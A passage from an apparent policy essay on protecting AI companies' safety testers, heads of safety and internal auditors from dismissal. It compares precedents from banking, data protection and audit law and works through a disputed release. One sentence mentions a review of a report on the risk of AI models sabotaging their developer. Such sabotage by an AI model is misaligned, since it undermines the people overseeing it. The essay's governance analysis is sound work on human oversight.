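| Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Fellow trustees choose successors each year | Independent of executives, but a large majority of shareholders can change the trust |
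| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Not specified | None published |
| Risk staff at Meta and xAI | Management | None published |
| Safety testers in California | Management | SB 53: anonymous reporting at large companies and a remedy after retaliation, but no bar on dismissal |
| Internal teams under the White House Accord | Not specified | A reporting line to independent directors |
| Outside auditors under the White House Accord | Not specified; the company hires them | A reporting line to independent directors |

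## Which protections against dismissal fit an AI company

AI companies can protect their safety staff from dismissal without waiting for a new law, but where they write the protection down affects how long it lasts. A company can rewrite an internal policy whenever it likes, but it usually needs the employee's agreement to change an employment contract. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and if a developer includes the protection in that framework, the state can fine it for failing to comply.

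The table compares seven protections. In the simple model of reporting, an overseer reports a finding if b > qL, where b is the value of being heard, q is the added chance of dismissal, and L is the loss from dismissal.

| Protection | Effect on q | Effect on L | Effect on b | Existing version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal only by independent directors | Lower | None | Higher if they also receive the reports | Heads of risk and audit at banks, compliance officers at US funds |
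| Removal only for cause | Lower | None | None | Data protection officers in Germany |
| Written notice to an outside body | Slightly lower | None | None | US companies that change auditor |
| Right to explain a departure | Lower | Slightly lower | Higher | Departing auditors of US companies |
| Fixed, non-renewable term | Lower | Lower as the term runs out | None | Head of the Government Accountability Office |
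| Severance and protected shares | Slightly lower | Lower | None | Unemployment benefits, in a weak form |
| Outside appointment and pay | Lower | None | None | Pollution auditors in Gujarat |

### Removal only by independent directors

Under this rule, a chief executive can propose removing the head of safety, but non-executive directors must agree first. Banks in the European Union already work this way. *Prudential Supervision*, an earlier version of the EU's rules, protected only the head of risk management. The Council of the European Union's text of a newer directive extends the protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit, so a bank may not remove any of the three without prior approval from the board members who supervise its managers. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) gave member states until 10 January 2026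 to put the new rules into national law.

In the United States, guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, give similar powers to the boards of large banks. The board or its risk committee approves the appointment, pay and removal of the chief risk executive, and the audit committee does the same for the chief audit executive. The OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for these guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). As of early September 2026, the OCC's list of final rules did not include the change.

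Rule 38a-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the chief compliance officers of investment funds. A fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal. The independent directors must also meet the officer separately at least once a year, and the rule forbids the fund's managers from coercing or misleading the officer. An AI company could copy this rule almost word for word. The yearly private meeting would be especially useful because the head of safety would not have to request a meeting and thereby reveal that something is wrong.

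Mayhew and Pike's laboratory markets and Carcello and Neal's studies of audit committees provide fairly good evidence for this protection. But directors offer little protection if a powerful chief executive influences who joins the board or a controlling shareholder can replace them.

A company can also avoid the rule by calling a removal something else. OpenAI's first head of preparedness lost the post but kept a job at the company. Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF (2022), has a procedure for senior posts at banks in which a "departure" includes a resignation, a dismissal, an agreed end to the contract and an internal transfer. An AI company could adopt this definition and add the break-up of the safety team and large cuts to its staff or computing time.

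### Removal only for cause

A company that adopts for-cause protection has to decide which causes justify dismissal. For a head of safety, the list might include misconduct, neglect of duty and technical work that outside experts find incompetent. It should leave out reorganisation, because a company can reorganise whenever it wants.

European data protection law offers a weaker and a stronger version of protection against dismissal. Many organisations in the EU must appoint a data protection officer to check how they handle personal information. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids them to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, or to tell the officer how to do it. The officer reports directly to top management. The organisation can still dismiss the officer for another reason, real or invented.

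German law requires a serious reason for dismissing a data protection officer. In 2018 the company Leistritz dismissed its officer during a reorganisation that moved the work to an outside provider, and German courts held that the reorganisation was not a good enough reason. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could set this stricter standard, as long as it did not keep an officer in post who was no longer qualified or did the job badly. German law also generally protects officers from dismissal for a year after they leave the post, which stops a company from transferring them and dismissing them soon afterwards.

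No study has isolated the effect of for-cause protection on overseers in companies. The closest evidence concerns a weaker protection, the right to sue over retaliatory dismissal. Fatal injuries fell when US states gave workers this right.

The easiest way to get around the rule is to search an overseer's conduct for a breach of confidentiality. To limit this, the company could require an outside lawyer to compare the case with those of other employees before any dismissal. It could also follow the steps the Supreme Court set out for Federal Reserve governors in the Lisa Cook case, giving the overseer the evidence and time to respond. The overseer should stay in the job until the directors decide.

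### Notice and the right to explain

When a US listed company changes its auditor, SEC rules require it to disclose within four business days whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, whether the audit committee approved the decision, and any important disagreements with the auditor over roughly the previous two years. The company must also ask the former auditor to state in a letter whether this disclosure is correct, and file the letter so that the public has both accounts.

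The European Banking Authority's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) says that significant banks should promptly tell their supervisor the main reasons for removing a head of risk, compliance or audit. The EBA (2026) has since published its final guidelines.

For an AI company, the outside body could be a state attorney general. OpenAI already has to notify California and Delaware of some changes to its governance. Notice lowers q a little, because an executive must put a reason in writing and may later have to defend it. US inspectors general also had a right to notice, but it protected them only when Congress reacted strongly. The notice should therefore arrive before the removal takes effect, and the recipient should have the power to question the directors and read the disputed finding.

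The right to explain a departure is more valuable to the overseer. If a dismissed tester can tell a regulator what the tests found, dismissal no longer keeps the finding inside the company. Executives then have less reason to dismiss the tester, which lowers q, and the tester has a second chance of being heard, which raises b. The right may also lower L slightly, because future employers are less likely to believe the tester was incompetent if a regulator has the tester's account.

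This right should be wider than SB 53's protection for reports to California's attorney general, because the tester may know only that an executive cancelled a test the company's framework did not require.

A company can try to buy the tester's silence in a severance agreement, as OpenAI did with its former staff until 2024. The employment contract should therefore say that no later agreement can remove the right. Testers might also avoid writing a letter because it marks them as accusers. The company could solve this by requiring a letter from everybody who leaves the safety team, including people it has promoted. Most letters would then be routine, and an executive could not infer a complaint from the existence of one. Unlike an auditor's letter, these could contain dangerous technical details, so the regulator should keep them confidential.

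### A fixed, non-renewable term

Limiting an overseer to a single term, like the 15-year term of the head of the Government Accountability Office, removes the hope of reappointment. Goncharov and colleagues linked that hope to central banks reporting small profits suspiciously often.

That is probably too long for an AI company, since a tester's knowledge may be out of date in two or three years. But the one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are very short. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a member with a one-year term would review about three models before needing reappointment, and a member with a single four-year term would review about 13.

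Eichenthal and colleagues suggest that the terms of inspectors general should not overlap with those of the officials who appoint them. A company cannot copy this exactly because chief executives have no fixed term, but it could stagger the terms of its safety officers so that no chief executive appoints them all at once.

A fixed term protects an overseer from early dismissal only if the company also limits the reasons for removal, as Erika McEntarfer's dismissal from the Bureau of Labor Statistics showed. The overseer will also need another job when the term ends, and hoping for one inside the company can discourage candor, as it may have at HBOS. An AI company could pay a former head of safety for a year after the term ends and bar them from its product and research management for two years.

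### Severance and protected equity

Guaranteed compensation can reduce L without limiting the company's power to dismiss anyone. A contract could require the company to give a tester all promised shares and a year's pay immediately if it removes the tester without proving misconduct. With a $300,000 guarantee, the tester in the earlier example would expect to lose $10,000 by reporting, instead of $40,000.

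This protection has some of the better evidence behind it. Workers made more safety complaints when states raised unemployment benefits, and became more selective about reporting harassment when North Carolina cut those benefits. It should also appeal to executives who worry about incompetent testers, because they can still dismiss a tester quickly if they are willing to pay.

However, that is also its main weakness. A company that expects a launch to earn $100 million will not hesitate to spend $300,000 to get rid of a tester. A company can also allege misconduct to avoid paying, or delay payment until the tester signs a promise not to speak. To prevent this, the company could deposit the money with a third party, who would pay the tester automatically unless an arbitrator found misconduct.

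The payment to a dismissed tester should not exceed what the tester loses. A tester who would lose $400,000 through dismissal but receive $600,000 might raise doubtful alarms in the hope of being fired.

Paying safety testers in shares causes a separate problem, because the value of the shares may depend on successful launches. Under the EBA's draft, banks should not link the pay of risk, compliance and audit staff to the performance of the activities they check. An AI company could follow this principle by paying its safety testers in cash. If it cannot match the value of the shares in cash, it could let testers sell their shares at a price set before they begin testing a model.

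### Appointment and pay by an outside body

An overseer is most independent when somebody outside the company chooses and pays them. AI companies could contribute to a fund that hires evaluators and assigns them to models at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. The fund should also pay for repeat checks, which were part of the same experiment.

The fund would suit outside evaluators better than employees. A company needs to choose the people who work with its engineers every day, and an outsider who arrives for three weeks will miss much of what those people know. Random assignment is also harder in AI than in pollution control, because only a few organisations can test the most advanced models.

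Companies could influence the fund by threatening to stop contributing, so the payments would have to be compulsory. They could also give an evaluator they disliked late or restricted access to the model. The contract should therefore specify when evaluators receive a model, and evaluators should publish any failure to meet those terms.

Partial protection has limits. The regulator must now approve Boeing's certification staff, but Boeing still pays and manages them, and some have continued to fear retaliation.

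### Keeping the costs down

All these protections can keep a bad overseer in place. Someone who is careless or alarmed by every result could delay safe models for years. A fixed term limits the damage, and outside experts could review a sample of the overseer's findings each year. The company could also give the head of safety a protected right to report, but no power to stop a launch. A mistaken warning would then take a few hours of the directors' time instead of delaying a launch by a month.

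Lenient overseers are harder to notice, since an inspector general who is protected from dismissal can also stay silent. Secretly giving the testers a model known to be dangerous would help, because a head of safety who failed to report the danger would give the company a documented reason for dismissal.

Leaks are more dangerous at AI companies than at most employers, because a stolen model or a recipe for a weapon could do great harm. If the company suspects a leak, it should be able to cut off someone's access to secrets within minutes, but it does not have to dismiss the person to do so. It can keep paying a suspended tester and preserve the tester's right to address the directors while an outsider examines the evidence. To stop executives from using suspensions as hidden dismissals, the company could require the directors to renew each one every two weeks.

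Executives may still share less information with a protected overseer, and the experience of US inspectors general suggests that a right of access doesn't prevent this on its own. A company could also log each request for access and how long the answer took, and send the log to the directors every month. The directors would then see if the head of safety had started receiving models three days before launch instead of three weeks.

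The hardest drawback to avoid is that whoever makes the appointment will select more carefully for loyalty, a problem that followed some central bank reforms. The directors could run the search themselves, instead of only approving the chief executive's choice, and ask safety researchers from outside the company to interview the candidates. They should also ask whether a candidate has ever delayed or opposed a launch, and what happened.

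### One officer, a small unit or everyone

Protecting only the head of safety is easy, and banks and data protection law offer precedents. But the head rarely runs the tests, and a protected head could still suppress bad news from the people who do. Staff auditors who had faced pressure most often named their own department as its source.

At the other extreme, a company could protect every safety researcher. A large company may have hundreds, many of whom build the systems that others test. The company would lose much of its freedom to change its research, and managers might avoid the rule by giving new staff a different job title.

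The best group to protect is probably a small unit of perhaps 10 to 20 people who test models before release and sign the results. The EBA's draft gives three conditions that could define such a unit: its staff do none of the work they check, it is separate from the teams that do that work, and its head does not report to anyone who manages those teams. Members would need protection from dismissal without director approval and the right to explain a departure, but they may not need fixed terms. Each member should also be able to attach a dissenting note to a report, so that the head cannot quietly remove a finding.

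The deputy head needs almost as much protection as the head. Eichenthal and colleagues propose that an inspector general's first deputy should have a fixed term and legislative confirmation, and should take over automatically if the inspector general leaves and nobody appoints a successor in time. Automatic succession makes dismissing the head far less useful to a chief executive who thinks, say, that a hand-picked replacement would drop a warning 80 per cent of the time and the deputy only 10 per cent of the time.

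Eichenthal and colleagues also want to protect inspectors general's budgets from punitive cuts. An AI company could promise its testing unit computing time equal to at least a fixed share of what it uses to develop each model. OpenAI also promised its Superalignment team computing power, but there was no independent body to enforce the promise.

Researchers outside the unit could still rely on the general laws against retaliation and, in California, on SB 53. Many of them will notice dangers before the unit does, so they need a way to pass their concerns to it without telling their managers.

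### Internal audit and cooling-off periods

An internal audit team would check whether the testing unit and the executives had followed the company's rules, including its rules on dismissal. Schuett suggests that the team could also be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. Because auditors belong to the company, staff could show them confidential evidence without sending it outside. But he warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

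Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the team:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | How a company could get rid of a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employees | They know the company and can see secrets on its own systems | Outsiders may not trust them | Dismiss or transfer the auditor |
| Outside firm | It is quick to set up and looks independent | It needs wide access to secrets and may also sell the company other services | Let the contract expire |
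| Employees with outside specialists | It combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Responsibilities can become confused | Stop inviting a particular specialist |

The last column adds to their comparison the suggestion that the directors should control both the employment of the head of audit and the contracts of outside specialists. Otherwise executives could leave a protected auditor in place and replace everyone who could check a difficult test.

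Gomez and colleagues think a permanent head of audit who can bring in outside specialists would give AI companies the most flexibility. The head of audit could see the most sensitive material personally and give the specialists only what they need. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models worked partly this way. METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying sensitive evidence. This protects secrets but makes the review depend on the candor of the employees who answer.

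Companies can change the arrangement as they grow. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and did most of it with its own staff by 2024.

AI companies will be tempted to recruit auditors from their own safety teams, because they understand the models. Gomez and colleagues warn that such auditors may judge controls they recently helped to design, and recommend a cooling-off period, which the auditing profession usually sets at 12 months. A tester who joined the audit team in January could review the company's computer security straight away, but would have to wait until the following January to review the tests. Companies forming internal teams in a hurry under the White House Accord may find this rule hard to follow at first, but outside specialists could do the restricted reviews in the meantime.

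A cooling-off period should also apply to auditors who move to research teams, because an auditor who hopes to run a team next year has a reason to judge it leniently now.

Internal auditors usually check high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for companies that release several major models in that time. Gomez and colleagues recommend adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, when something unexpected happens, such as a launch without the required safety approvals. A company could also start a rapid review whenever someone leaves the testing unit. The auditors would check what the person had been working on and whether any finding had disappeared.

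An audit that covers only governance can be misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents but failed to fix a known weakness before hackers exploited it in 2017. An AI company's auditors should therefore also repeat some of the tests themselves.

### A disputed release, with and without protection

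Suppose that ten days before a launch, tests suggest that a new model gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus. The head of safety evaluations thinks there is an even chance the result is right and wants four weeks to check.

Under at-will employment, the head first tells the research lead, who thinks the test is flawed and mentions that a rival is about to launch. The chief executive, who sets the head's pay, says in a meeting that the problem sounds minor. Nobody threatens the head, who must now decide whether to make a written request for the delay.

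Asking would raise the head's chance of losing the job over the next year from 2 to 22 per cent, so q is 0.20. Dismissal would cost the head $1.2 million in shares and pay, so the expected loss is $240,000. The head would give up $200,000 to be heard if the result were certain, but only $100,000 at even odds. Both amounts are less than the expected loss, so the head writes that the model "showed some relevant knowledge" and recommends more tests after the launch. The directors receive a reassuring report even though no one has been dismissed.

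The next table uses illustrative figures to show how different protections would change the decision. The last column shows how confident the head would need to be in the result to ask for a delay.

| Protection | q | L | Expected loss | Value of being heard if certain | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | $1.2 million | $240,000 | $200,000 | Never asks |
| Written notice only | 0.18 | $1.2 million | $216,000 | $200,000 | Never asks |
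| Severance and protected shares only | 0.20 | $400,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 | 40% |
| Director approval and for-cause rule only | 0.05 | $1.2 million | $60,000 | $200,000 | 30% |
| Combined package | 0.05 | $400,000 | $20,000 | $300,000 | 7% |

In this example, either severance or control by the directors would be enough to get a result with even odds reported. The combined package, which includes a direct line to the directors and the right to explain a departure, matters most for weaker signs of danger. Those two protections raise the value of being heard to $300,000.

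The package also brings more false alarms. If the head judges well, 85 out of 100 warnings at 15 per cent confidence will be wrong. A company that delayed every launch for four weeks after such a warning would soon want to abolish the package, so the directors need a quick way to check. With the package, the dispute might go as follows:

1. The testing unit sends the result to the independent directors and the executives at the same time.
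2. The head asks for a delay in writing and gives the odds. The chief executive writes a reply, and neither can edit the other's note.
3. The directors hire an outside specialist to repeat the test on the company's own computers, which takes five days.
4. The specialist finds that the model helps less than the head feared. The directors allow the launch on time, with an extra filter on questions about viruses, and record their reasons.

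A month later, the chief executive proposes to dismiss the head for discussing the test with the specialist on an unapproved messaging app. The head receives the evidence, has two weeks to reply, and continues to test the next model during that time. An outside lawyer finds that a dozen engineers had used the same app for work and received only a warning. The directors reject the dismissal and give the head the same warning.

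The lawyer might instead have found that the head sent the model's design to a competitor. The directors could then approve the dismissal for misconduct, without severance. They would send their reasons to the attorney general, who would also receive the head's letter. The deputy would take over that day, with full access to the test results and the same protection.
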